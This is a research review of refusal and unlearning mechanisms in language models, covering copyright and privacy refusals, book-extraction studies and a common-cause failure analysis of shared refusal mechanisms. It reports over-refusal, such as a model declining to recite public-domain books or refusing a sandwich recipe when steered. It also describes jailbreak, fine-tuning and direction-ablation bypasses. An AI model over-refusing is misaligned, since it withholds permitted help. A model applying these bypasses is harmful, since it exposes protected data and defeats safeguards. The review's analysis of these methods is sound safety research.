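None of these attacks removed directions from the activations, and neither jailbreak prompt had been adapted to the method. This is a large gap in the testing, because earlier researchers had found RMU resistant to standard optimised prompts, and Łucki and colleagues broke it only after adapting their attack to how RMU works.

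### Forget-Aware Self-Distillation: two signals in one training run

The second design changes the model's weights so that it both loses the knowledge and refuses to answer. It comes from Chen and colleagues, the team whose work on image-and-text models the previous section described, not the group behind the 2025 audit. They call the goal "honest ignorance", meaning that the model should say it doesn't know because it no longer knows.

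In the part already described, which Chen and colleagues call the behaviour channel, the model learns from a frozen copy of itself to decline. But if the model in training has already written "Jasper", the copy tends to complete the name with "Norwood", which teaches the model the fact it should forget. They therefore block the tokens of the answer before the model learns from the copy's predictions.

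The knowledge channel lowers the probability of the answer directly. It uses the NPO loss, but only on the tokens *S* that contain the protected fact:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{span}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\sum_{t \in S} \log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)\right]$$

In the sentence "The person's name is Jasper Norwood", *S* covers only the name, so the model can keep its grammar and style. Training always computes this loss on the true answer, so the loss still works after the model has begun to refuse.

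To test whether refusals were hiding knowledge, Chen and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B 120 questions about people it had been made to forget, then repeated them in a form that allowed only a letter as the answer. For comparison, they either told the original model to say "I don't know" or steered it toward that reply. They computed the steering vector from prompts that described the person as unknown, rather than from harmful requests.

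| Treatment | Replied exactly "I don't know" | Correct when forced to choose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 64.2% |
| Instruction | 100% | 43.3% |
| Steering | 92.5% | 45.8% |
| Forget-Aware Self-Distillation | 70.0% | 15.8% |

Steering produced convincing refusals, but the model still answered multiple-choice questions correctly far more often than the 25% expected from guessing. Refusals derived from a model's responses admitting ignorance can therefore hide knowledge, just as those derived from safety training can.

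The last figure raises the opposite concern. If a model reliably avoids the right answer, an attacker could find it by picking the option the model ranks lowest. Chen and colleagues found that the model ranked the correct option last 24% of the time, close to the 25% expected by chance. When they rotated the options through all four positions, accuracy was 27.7%. By these tests, the model's answers no longer helped identify the correct option.

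Chen and colleagues also tried to isolate the two channels by removing each in turn. Forced-choice accuracy was 50.0% without the knowledge channel and 58.3% without the behaviour channel. The second figure is close to that of the untreated model, although the loss that targets the answer was still in place. Chen and colleagues describe the channels as complementary, but these results suggest the stronger claim that most of the forgetting depended on training them together. Form-dependent bias may be part of the reason, because suppressing the words of a name need not affect the choice of a letter.

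Several changes to the prompt failed to recover the forgotten knowledge. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 5.0% with the original wording and between 1.7% and 3.9% with an irrelevant opening, reworded questions, a jailbreak instruction or a reply already begun in an affirmative style. These tests require no access to the weights, although not every service lets users begin the model's reply.

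Forgetting was much less reliable on the benchmark's separate test set, which combines reworded questions with altered portraits. The scores below compare the untreated and treated models.

| Model | Multiple-choice accuracy | Overlap in open answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 49.2% → 7.5% | 0.319 → 0.348 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 60.8% → 40.0% | 0.354 → 0.329 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 41.7% → 35.8% | 0.227 → 0.203 |

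In open-ended answers, the overlap with the truth barely changed in any model and rose slightly in the smallest. The altered portraits are the more likely cause, because rewording alone had not brought the knowledge back. MLLMEraser, which steers only the inputs it recognises, had a similar weakness. If a person has asked a company to delete their data, another photograph of their face might be enough to get around the restriction.

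The robustness tests did not include further training or changes to the activations, the two kinds of intervention that recovered the most knowledge in Łucki and colleagues' experiments. They also did not measure whether the models still refused harmful requests. The forced-choice results suggest that if refusal were disabled in the 8-billion-parameter model, questions with the original portraits would reveal little, but questions with altered portraits might still reveal a good deal because the treatment left much of that knowledge accessible.

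## Copyright and privacy refusals in deployed systems

The experiments so far used models whose weights and activations researchers could inspect. Commercial systems hide both, so an outside tester sees only requests and replies. A refusal may come from the model or from a separate filter that checks its inputs or outputs.

In its system card for GPT-4 (2023), a document on the model's risks and safeguards, OpenAI says it trained the model to reject requests for personal information and removed such information from the training data where feasible. In the system card for GPT-4o (2024), OpenAI says it trained the model to refuse requests for copyrighted content and filters the model's audio output for music. OpenAI does not explain in either document whether these refusals share an internal mechanism with safety refusals.

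### Extracting books from four commercial models

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four commercial models would reproduce whole books. The tests ran in August and September 2025 on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, which newer models have since replaced. The researchers gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and kept asking for more if it did. They tried 13 books, 11 of them in copyright in the United States, and chose most of the 13 because an open model had already memorised large parts of the text.

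Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied directly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did not, so the team used a general-purpose jailbreak from earlier research that nobody had designed for copyright. They then measured the share of each book they had recovered:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{m}{|B|}$$

Here $|B|$ is the number of words in the book. The count *m* includes only words that the model reproduced in the right order, in nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. This makes chance matches very unlikely but leaves out some genuine copying, such as passages in the wrong order. The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

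| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of book recovered | Longest passage | Cost after the opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced nearly all of two public-domain books and of *1984*, which is in copyright in the United States. These results were exceptions, as most experiments recovered 10% of the book or less. For one of the copyrighted novels, none of the four models got past the opening. The models also failed to reproduce a novel published in July 2025, after their training had ended, which is consistent with the other results coming from memorised text.

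Ahmed and colleagues warn against using the figures to rank the models, because they used different settings for each one and mostly report the best single run. GPT-4.1's low score, for example, is partly due to refusal. The model refused to continue after the first chapter, but the team recovered more text when they restarted at the beginning of each later chapter. It also sometimes answered a request after refusing an identical one.

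The form of a refusal can indicate whether it came from the model or a separate filter. Grok 3 stopped partway through *1984* and offered to "continue the narrative in a way that respects the source material", which looks like the model's own reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes returned only a link to Google's documentation on preventing the recitation of copyrighted material. This suggests a filter, which could keep working even if the model had lost its ability to refuse.

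### How often models refuse to recite

*RECAP* (Duarte, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models refused when given a passage's opening and asked for the rest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 96.2% of requests and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 85.2%, while GPT-4.1 refused 2.9% and DeepSeek-V3 refused 1.6%. In a separate test with a different kind of prompt, one fixed jailbreak overcame more than 75% of each model's refusals.

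The refusal rates reported by Duarte and colleagues seem to conflict with the findings of Ahmed and colleagues, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied and GPT-4.1 resisted. The two studies used different wording for their requests and different definitions of success. Duarte and colleagues counted any serious attempt at the passage as compliance, even an inaccurate one, while Ahmed and colleagues continued only if the reply closely matched the book. GPT-4.1 may often have answered in its own words, which would count as compliance under the first definition and failure under the second. A refusal rate measured from a model's replies therefore depends heavily on the prompt and the scoring.

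Some of these refusals withheld text that was not under copyright. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was asked directly, its replies had an average overlap of only 0.051 with public-domain books such as *Frankenstein* and *Pride and Prejudice*. With the full RECAP procedure, the overlap rose to 0.819, so the model had memorised much of the text and had been declining to recite it. It seems to have reacted more to the request for recitation than to the books' legal status, which makes this over-refusal.

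RECAP also gives the model hints about what its previous attempt got wrong, and these hints could supply the missing text. Duarte and colleagues checked this with five books published after the models were trained. They recovered at most one 40-token passage per book and model, compared with about 3,000 such passages from the first Harry Potter book with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The jailbreak overcame most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusals, but the final overlap with copyrighted books was only 0.212, compared with 0.47 for GPT-4.1. Duarte and colleagues suggest that Google's filters blocked text after the model had produced it, though they could not observe this directly. Gemini may also have memorised less.

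### Why a shared bypass does not establish a shared mechanism

In both studies, a bypass developed for general use also defeated copyright refusals. A developer therefore can't assume that a copyright restriction is safe from methods aimed at other restrictions. The results are much weaker evidence that copyright and safety refusals depend on the same internal mechanism.

A jailbreak might weaken a decision to refuse that both kinds share. It might instead disguise the request, so that separate detectors for harm and copyright both miss it. Or it might simply give an unreliable refusal many chances to fail. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is

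$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

A refusal that holds 99.6% of the time has about a 64% chance of failing at least once in 258 attempts. So repeated attempts could defeat two refusals even if they have nothing in common inside the model.

A better outside test would use the same jailbreak on harmful, copyright and privacy requests to the same system, and record whether the attempts that defeat one refusal also defeat the others. An outside tester still could not run the kind of removal experiment that researchers used on political refusals, because that requires access to the model's activations.

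### A copyright refusal feature in an open model

OpenAI has published the weights of GPT-OSS-20B, so researchers can examine it more closely. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared it with a DeepSeek model using a crosscoder, which works like a sparse autoencoder but decomposes the activations of two models at once. This helps researchers find features that only one of the models has. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controls copyright refusal, although they had not been looking for one.

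Steering against this feature stopped the refusals, while steering toward it made the model decline harmless requests on copyright grounds, including one for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich recipe. This is good evidence that an identifiable feature inside a model can control a developer's copyright restriction.

These results do not show that the control is separate from safety refusal. The feature is exclusive only in that the DeepSeek model has no equivalent, which is not evidence of how it relates to other refusals inside GPT-OSS-20B. The mention of copyright in the replies is also weak evidence, because steering can change the reason a model gives for refusing. The feature might detect copyright and pass that signal to a general refusal mechanism.

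When steering removed its refusals, GPT-OSS-20B usually invented text instead of reciting the work. It may never have memorised the passages, or the steering may have damaged its recall, since its replies also became much less coherent. In either case, bypassing a refusal is different from extracting the text, so studies should report the two separately.

### Recovering memorised text by further training

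Some companies let customers fine-tune commercial models on their own data. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used this option in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* to test whether the memorised text was still in the models. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on books by one author, then tested them on other books, including some by other authors.

Before this training, GPT-4o did not reproduce more than 26 consecutive words of any of the 81 test books. Afterwards, the longest exact passage from any of the three models exceeded 460 words. The training data did not contain the test books, so passages of that length must have come from earlier training.

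Liu and colleagues also report that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, accepts the long passages as genuine but rejects this figure. Cooper, who co-wrote the book-extraction study, points out that the measure counts matches of only five words, pooled over 100 replies to each prompt. Researchers usually require a match of about 37 words before they call it memorised. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the passages, from which a capable model could rebuild short phrases without having memorised them.

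A breakdown in Liu and colleagues' own paper supports much of this criticism. When they tested the models on authors outside the training data, 76.6% of the words counted as reproduced were in matches of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in matches of 50 or more. A few books are clear exceptions. With GPT-4o, for example, matches of at least 50 words covered 68.9% of *Coraline*.

Cooper's other main objection is that Liu and colleagues did not run the procedure on books published after the models' training, a test that would show how high the score can go by chance. They did train GPT-4o on machine-written stories as a control. Its score on *The Handmaid's Tale* then rose from 6.3% to 19.4%, while its longest exact passage stayed at 18 words. At least some of the headline score therefore seems to reflect something other than recovered text.

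The evidence on suppression is stronger for Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta published the model both before and after training it to follow instructions. The earlier version reproduced much of the test books, and the later version reproduced very little. Further training the later version on novels by Haruki Murakami restored most of the lost reproduction. This measurement has the same weaknesses as the rest of the study, but the comparison suggests that instruction training hid the text without removing it.

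GPT-4o, however, answered the original prompts with passages that followed the plot in its own words instead of refusing. Further training may therefore have changed how the model writes as well as whether it refuses, so the recovered text is not clear evidence that the training disabled a refusal mechanism.

### Newer models and personal data

The extraction studies above cover models released in 2024 and 2025. Evidence on later models mostly concerns other behaviour. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) measures how often AI agents break copyright law while building websites, designing merchandise or preparing pitch decks. Claude 4.5 Opus broke it in 27.6% of trials on average and Gemini 3 Pro in 28.7%. With neutral instructions, GPT-5.1 broke it in about 42% of trials. Newer models therefore still often fail to respect copyright in ordinary tasks, but the agents were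 not reciting books, so the results do not show whether the models would resist extraction.

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) compares how models respond to 14 categories of restricted requests, including privacy and intellectual property. Claude Opus 4.6's non-compliance rate was 50% for requests about indiscriminate weapons and 100% in several other categories. Because the rate varies so much by category, a model's overall refusal rate would be a poor guide to how it treats copyright or personal data.

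There is less evidence on whether bypasses expose personal data in commercial systems. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) got an early version of ChatGPT to reproduce parts of its training data, including names, email addresses and phone numbers. They did not ask for particular people's details, so the result is evidence of leakage more than of a failed privacy refusal. Liu and colleagues also cite two later studies in which further training on text containing personal data recovered personal data from earlier training.

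Privacy is harder to test in this way. Anyone can check a reply against a published novel, but a tester can verify a private address only if they already know it and have a good reason to use it. A system with web search might also find the address online, so the reply would not be evidence of what the model's weights contain. Researchers who steered open models toward privacy refusals avoided some of these problems by using mostly invented records.

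### Does suppression satisfy the law?

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), storing personal data counts as processing it. Article 17 gives people the right to have their data erased on certain grounds, such as withdrawn consent or unlawful processing, with exceptions that include freedom of expression. If a model's weights contain someone's personal data, a refusal does not erase it.

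Regulators have disagreed about whether a model's weights can contain personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting people's data from it and the chance of obtaining that data through queries are both insignificant, given all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

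Refusals and filters can help protect against someone who queries the model, though high bypass rates would weaken the case for relying on them. They offer little protection against someone who has the weights. The Board considers that if a developer trained a model unlawfully, a regulator may order the deletion of the training data or even of the model, where that is proportionate.

In a July 2024 discussion paper, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models do not store personal data, so people's rights apply to a system's inputs and outputs and not to the model itself. On that view, reliably blocking the output could go much further toward satisfying an erasure request than it would if the model stored the data.

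Copyright law raises a similar question, and two European courts gave contrasting answers in November 2025. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a German music rights society sued over the lyrics of nine songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. The Munich Regional Court held that the lyrics memorised in the model and those in its replies were both infringing copies. If that is right, refusing every request for the lyrics would prevent the infringing replies but leave an infringing copy in the weights.

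In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy", because its weights did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. Getty had already dropped its claim about the generated images, partly because Stability AI had blocked the prompts that produced them.

The rulings concern different kinds of model and different legal rules, so they do not directly contradict each other. The Munich court also had evidence that the model could reproduce the lyrics almost exactly. OpenAI's appeal against the Munich ruling was still pending in July 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a news report on laut.de. The same court had just ruled largely in GEMA's favour against the AI music company Suno, in a decision that was also not yet final. In London, the Court of Appeal was due to hear Getty's appeal in November 2026, according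 to the law firm Pinsent Masons in *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

Developers may be liable for a model's replies even where the law does not treat the model itself as a copy. An adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable when Gemini's replies infringe copyright, as Law360 reports in *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. Blocking exact copies may not be enough to avoid liability. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) notes that a model can sometimes produce a nearly exact copy of a work even when nobody can extract the work word for word.

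In June 2025, two US federal judges ruled that training a language model on books can be fair use, an exception to copyright. Ahmed and colleagues note that the authors who sued had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. Authors in later cases may have this evidence, but courts may also consider how much effort it took to extract the text. An author would have a stronger example in a book that Gemini 2.5 Pro continued on request for $2.44 than in one that took 258 jailbreak attempts and about $120 to get from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

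## Whether one shared mechanism is a single point of failure

A single point of failure is a component whose loss alone disables a whole system. Engineers analyse this risk as common-cause failure, in which one event defeats several protections at once. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, considers two barriers against the same accident. Let $q_{cc}$ be the probability that a common cause defeats both, and let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the probabilities that each barrier fails on its own when no common cause occurs. Then

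$$P(\text{both fail}) = q_{cc} + (1 - q_{cc})\,q_1 q_2$$

If two barriers each fail independently once in 100 times, both fail together once in 10,000 times. A common cause that disables both once in 1,000 times raises this to about 11 in 10,000. Although the common cause is ten times rarer than either barrier's own failures, it accounts for about nine-tenths of the joint failures.

### Several protections against one hazard, or one mechanism for several purposes

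*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies this reasoning to techniques for preventing AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If the failures are perfectly correlated, they all fail together 10% of the time, so nine of the techniques add no protection.

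Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. They judged that the techniques easiest to adopt, including training on human feedback, share almost all their weaknesses. They therefore argue that a less reliable technique can be worth more than a more reliable one if it fails under different conditions. Their analysis is theoretical and, as they acknowledge, exploratory.

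In their example, every technique guards against the same hazard, so an accident happens only if all of them fail. But when a model uses refusal for safety, forgetting and privacy, each restriction guards against a different hazard. If the privacy restriction fails, safety refusal would not keep someone's address secret. Sharing a mechanism therefore doesn't remove a backup here, because the restrictions never backed each other up.

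Dangerous knowledge is an exception, because developers want unlearning to be a second barrier in case a jailbreak defeats safety refusal. If the unlearning works by triggering safety refusal, the same jailbreak can defeat both barriers.

### Three restrictions that each fail 5% of the time

Suppose a model has three restrictions, each guarding against a different hazard, and an attack defeats each one with probability 5%. If the failures are independent, the probabilities are

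$$P(\text{at least one fails}) = 1 - 0.95^3 \approx 14.3\%, \qquad P(\text{all fail}) = 0.05^3 = 0.0125\%$$

If the three restrictions share one mechanism completely, they fail together or not at all, so the probability that at least one fails and the probability that all three fail are both 5%. The expected number of failures is 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 whether the restrictions share a mechanism or fail independently. Sharing therefore makes breaches rarer, but each breach defeats all three restrictions.

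Real restrictions probably fall somewhere between these extremes. The beta-factor model handles such cases by assigning a fraction *β* of each component's failures to a common cause. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat describe it as the de facto standard, because the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 considers it. With *β* = 0.2, a common cause defeats all three restrictions with probability 0.2 × 5% = 1%, and each restriction also fails on its own with probability 4%. This gives

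$$P(\text{at least one fails}) = 1 - 0.99 \times 0.96^3 \approx 12.4\%$$

$$P(\text{all fail}) = 0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.04^3 \approx 1.0\%$$

| | Independent | One-fifth shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one fails | 14.3% | 12.4% | 5% |
| All three fail | 0.0125% | 1.0% | 5% |
| Expected number of failures | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Even this modest amount of sharing makes a total failure about 80 times more likely, but lowers the chance of at least one failure by only two percentage points. The value of one-fifth is only an illustration. Ablating a safety direction removed about three-quarters of Qwen's refusals for inability or missing information but only a quarter of Gemma's, so the right value probably differs between models. Those figures do not estimate *β*, because they measure the effect of one intervention rather than the share of failures with a common cause.

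Which arrangement is better depends on how the harms combine. If three breaches do three times as much harm as one, the expected harm is the same either way. If any breach would force a company to withdraw its model, sharing one mechanism is better because breaches are rarer. Separate mechanisms are better if the breaches make each other more harmful. For example, a stalker who can get both a person's address and advice on following them is more dangerous than one who can get only the address.

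### Why attackers break the model's assumptions

The calculation treats failure as random, with a fixed probability. This is reasonable for a corroding valve, but an attacker looks for the input that makes a restriction fail. The probability also depends on the model. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) tested one published attack that succeeded for 2% of harmful goals on Llama 2 and for all of them on Llama 3.

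Attackers can also try again, keep what works and share it. Suppose each new idea for a bypass has a 5% chance of defeating a given mechanism. An attacker then needs 20 ideas on average to defeat one shared mechanism, and 60 to defeat three separate ones in turn. Separate mechanisms therefore mean more work and delay for a persistent attacker, but all three eventually fail. Once someone publishes a bypass, it may work nearly every time for anyone who copies it, until the developer repairs the model.

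A single attacker can therefore be the common cause of failure, even when the protections work in different ways. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), Alotaibi and Ahmed tested this with seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open chat model. The safeguards included a separate model that screens requests and replies, a filter for unlikely text, and classifiers that read Vicuna's activations. The researchers ran an attack that adapted to each safeguard, recorded which of 100 harmful requests got through, and calculated how strongly these results correlated between safeguards.

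As a baseline for the correlations, they ran the same attack twice on the model without any safeguard. The two sets of results had a correlation of 0.62, partly because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others. No pair of safeguards had a correlation measurably above this baseline, so the fact that their failures coincided was not evidence of a shared mechanism. The same caution would apply if a test found that safety and privacy refusals often failed together.

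Multiplying the failure rates of safeguards tested separately also proved unreliable. In every comparison precise enough to judge, the result was lower than the attack success rate against the assembled system. A developer who measured three restrictions separately and combined the results as in the table above could underestimate the risk in the same way.

### Open weights and hosted services

A developer who offers a model only as a service can respond to a bypass by blocking the known prompt, retraining the model or suspending an account. If several restrictions share a mechanism, one repair may restore them all. Users of the service can send prompts and sometimes fine-tune the model, but they cannot ablate a direction in its activations.

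None of these repairs changes a model that someone has already downloaded. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that people can use and modify open-weight models without the developer's oversight or control. One person can remove the refusal mechanism and share the edited model, so others can use it without finding a bypass themselves.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 3,471 models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026 whose makers had deliberately weakened or removed safety behaviour. Others had repackaged these models an average of 2.4 times each, mostly so that they would run on ordinary computers. One account responsible for 936 repackaged models later disappeared from the site, but copies remained elsewhere. These counts are approximate because a language model classified the repositories and no human checked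 its accuracy.

Separate mechanisms can still be useful in a downloaded model, but mainly to keep users from removing a restriction by accident. Someone who removes the general refusal direction so that the model will answer questions about violent fiction might leave a separate privacy restriction intact. Anyone who wants to remove the privacy restriction can look for its direction too.

### The case for sharing

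Safety refusal gets more attention than most other restrictions. Developers train it, outside researchers attack it, and public benchmarks measure it in every new model. A small team that has to make a model forget some contracts would not have the resources to test a new mechanism as thoroughly. If sharing the refusal mechanism reduced the failure probability in the example from 5% to 2%, the expected number of failures would fall from 0.15 to 0.06, and the chance of any breach would be 2% instead of 14.3%.

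This argument depends on a borrowed refusal being as reliable as safety refusal, which existing evidence does not establish. An outside test recovered much of the contract data that LUNAR had protected, and an instruction to obey undid refusal training about real people. The second result concerns refusals learned from examples, so a refusal borrowed through a steering vector might be harder to undo.

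A shared mechanism could also spread improvements. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), Coalson and Hong trained five models to keep refusing even after the usual refusal direction was removed. The average success rate of six jailbreaks fell to 1.6%. If forgetting and privacy relied on the same mechanism, this training might make them more robust without further work.

Coalson and Hong tested only safety refusal, and the benefit may not carry over to other uses of refusal. Their training taught the models new ways to get from a harmful request to a refusal. A question about a forgotten contract is harmless, so it may not activate these new pathways. If LUNAR had shifted such questions along the original direction, the refusal to answer them could still depend on that direction alone.

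There is better evidence that reusing a model's refusal mechanism produces coherent answers, such as the LUNAR model's reply about the contract date. These answers help users regardless of how the restriction performs under attack.

Sharing one mechanism may also make failures easier to notice. A developer who damages safety refusal while updating a model will probably find out from routine safety tests, whereas a separate privacy restriction could stop working without anyone checking it. This argument seems strong for accidental damage, though no experiment described here tests it. It is weaker for jailbreaks, which leave the model unchanged.

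### The case against sharing

The main objection is that one bypass could defeat refusals for every purpose. Coalson and Hong found that six different jailbreaks all reduced activation along the refusal direction in most cases, by up to 83%. This evidence is much broader than that of Arditi and colleagues, who had studied a single optimised string. It makes suppression of the refusal direction a plausible common cause of the jailbreaks' success, though only for safety refusal. General-purpose jailbreaks have also defeated copyright refusals in commercial models, but not necessarily through the same mechanism.

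Sharing also gives more people a reason to attack the mechanism. Few users want help with a weapon, but many might want the text of a novel. If a copyright restriction relies on safety refusal, those users will look for ways around safety refusal, and anyone can reuse what they find. This is an inference from the incentives, and these studies did not measure it.

Developers trying to reduce over-refusal could accidentally weaken the other restrictions. When Coalson and Hong increased the weight that Gemma-2-2B's training gave to answering harmless prompts, compliance with those prompts rose from 40.8% to 94.5%. Safety refusal weakened little in absolute terms, with the success rate of jailbreaks rising from 0.1% to 1.8%.

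A restriction on forgotten facts might lose much more. To reduce over-refusal, developers train a model to answer questions that contain nothing harmful, and a question about a contract's date contains nothing harmful. Unless the training data include the forget set paired with refusals, the model could learn to answer the questions it is supposed to decline. Coalson and Hong's experiment had no forgetting or privacy restriction, so it neither supports nor rules out this effect.

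Users who remove safety refusal for harmless reasons could cause a similar loss. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used, recommended or defaulted to models without safety behaviour. It classified 25% as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, meaning they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. About 16% of the applications processed documents, the use for which a restriction on reading out personal data would matter most.

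10a Labs did not test whether these models had also lost privacy restrictions. The closest experimental evidence is Mushtaq and colleagues' finding that training away safety refusals also weakened privacy refusals. The models in that study already had those privacy refusals, and a restriction added later through a steering vector could be more or less durable.

### What the remedies still share

According to *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, two protections are less likely to fail from the same cause if they use different measurements, technologies, signal paths or power sources. Restrictions on a language model can similarly differ in what information they depend on, which weights they use, and who controls them. The table compares four remedies on these three points.

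| Remedy | What it still shares with safety refusal | If users can edit the weights | Covers data in a user's own documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate refusal directions | The model's weights, and possibly later steps that produce a refusal | Users can remove each direction | Yes |
| Outside filter | The text it checks, and sometimes the model's activations | Users can leave the filter out | Yes |
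| Erasure | The model's weights, but not the decision to refuse | Holds only if the knowledge is really gone | No |
| Leaving data out of training | Nothing that an attack on refusal could disable | Holds unless someone trains the model on the data | No |

**Separate directions.** Coalson and Hong show that training can create refusal pathways that work independently of each other. They find a direction that controls refusal, remove it together with all the directions found earlier, and train the model to refuse harmful requests without them. They repeat this up to ten times. In Llama-3-8B, ablating all ten directions raised the success rate of harmful requests only from 0% to 1%. In a comparison model trained with only the newest direction removed in each round, the rate rose to 97%.

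These pathways provide several protections for one purpose. Keeping several purposes apart would require separate pathways that respond to private data or forgotten facts and still work when safety refusal is removed. This seems feasible, because political refusals and refusals the model makes when instructed to are already partly independent of safety refusal. But different kinds of refusal share many internal features, and separate directions may lead to the same later step. A developer would have to remove each pathway in turn and check that the other restrictions still work.

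A filter that reads only the request and the reply can keep working after the model has lost its ability to refuse. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, a separate screening model reduced one attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. A second attack, in which another language model rewrote its own prompts, got past the filter 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget. The filter was still useful, but much weaker than the first result suggested.

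Some safeguards outside the model's own training still depend on its refusal mechanism. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that a growing number of safety tools read or steer the refusal direction. An attack that suppresses this direction could mislead such a tool and stop the refusal at the same time. One of Alotaibi and Ahmed's classifiers, which read activations from a middle layer, had a similar weakness. It separated ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones well but blocked none of the attack's prompts, because the attack had moved their scores into the harmless range.

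Adding filters can also increase over-refusal. Alotaibi and Ahmed's full set of safeguards had a false-refusal rate of 83%, compared with the 60% they had predicted from separate tests. Luo and Han tested 15 safeguards against 19 attacks and found that well-chosen combinations can improve safety with little loss of quality. Their result may be more favourable because they first discarded combinations that made ordinary answers much worse. They tested only single-message attacks by users who see only the model's replies.

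Disabling a model's refusals cannot reveal a fact that has been erased from the model. Full erasure would therefore end the dependence on refusal, but most current methods don't achieve it, as Łucki and colleagues' recovery tests showed. Designs that handle erasure and refusal separately still give an attacker two different problems to solve, provided that the erasure changes more than the model's choice of words.

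The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites evidence that filtering harmful topics out of the training data protects open-weight models more robustly, although it describes safeguards for such models as immature overall. A model trained this way has no hidden copy of the data to recover. However, the developer has to know what to exclude before training, and a person may ask for deletion years later. The model could also find the same information through web search. Leaving data out of training also has no effect on data in a document that a user uploads, which only a refusal or a filter can withhold.
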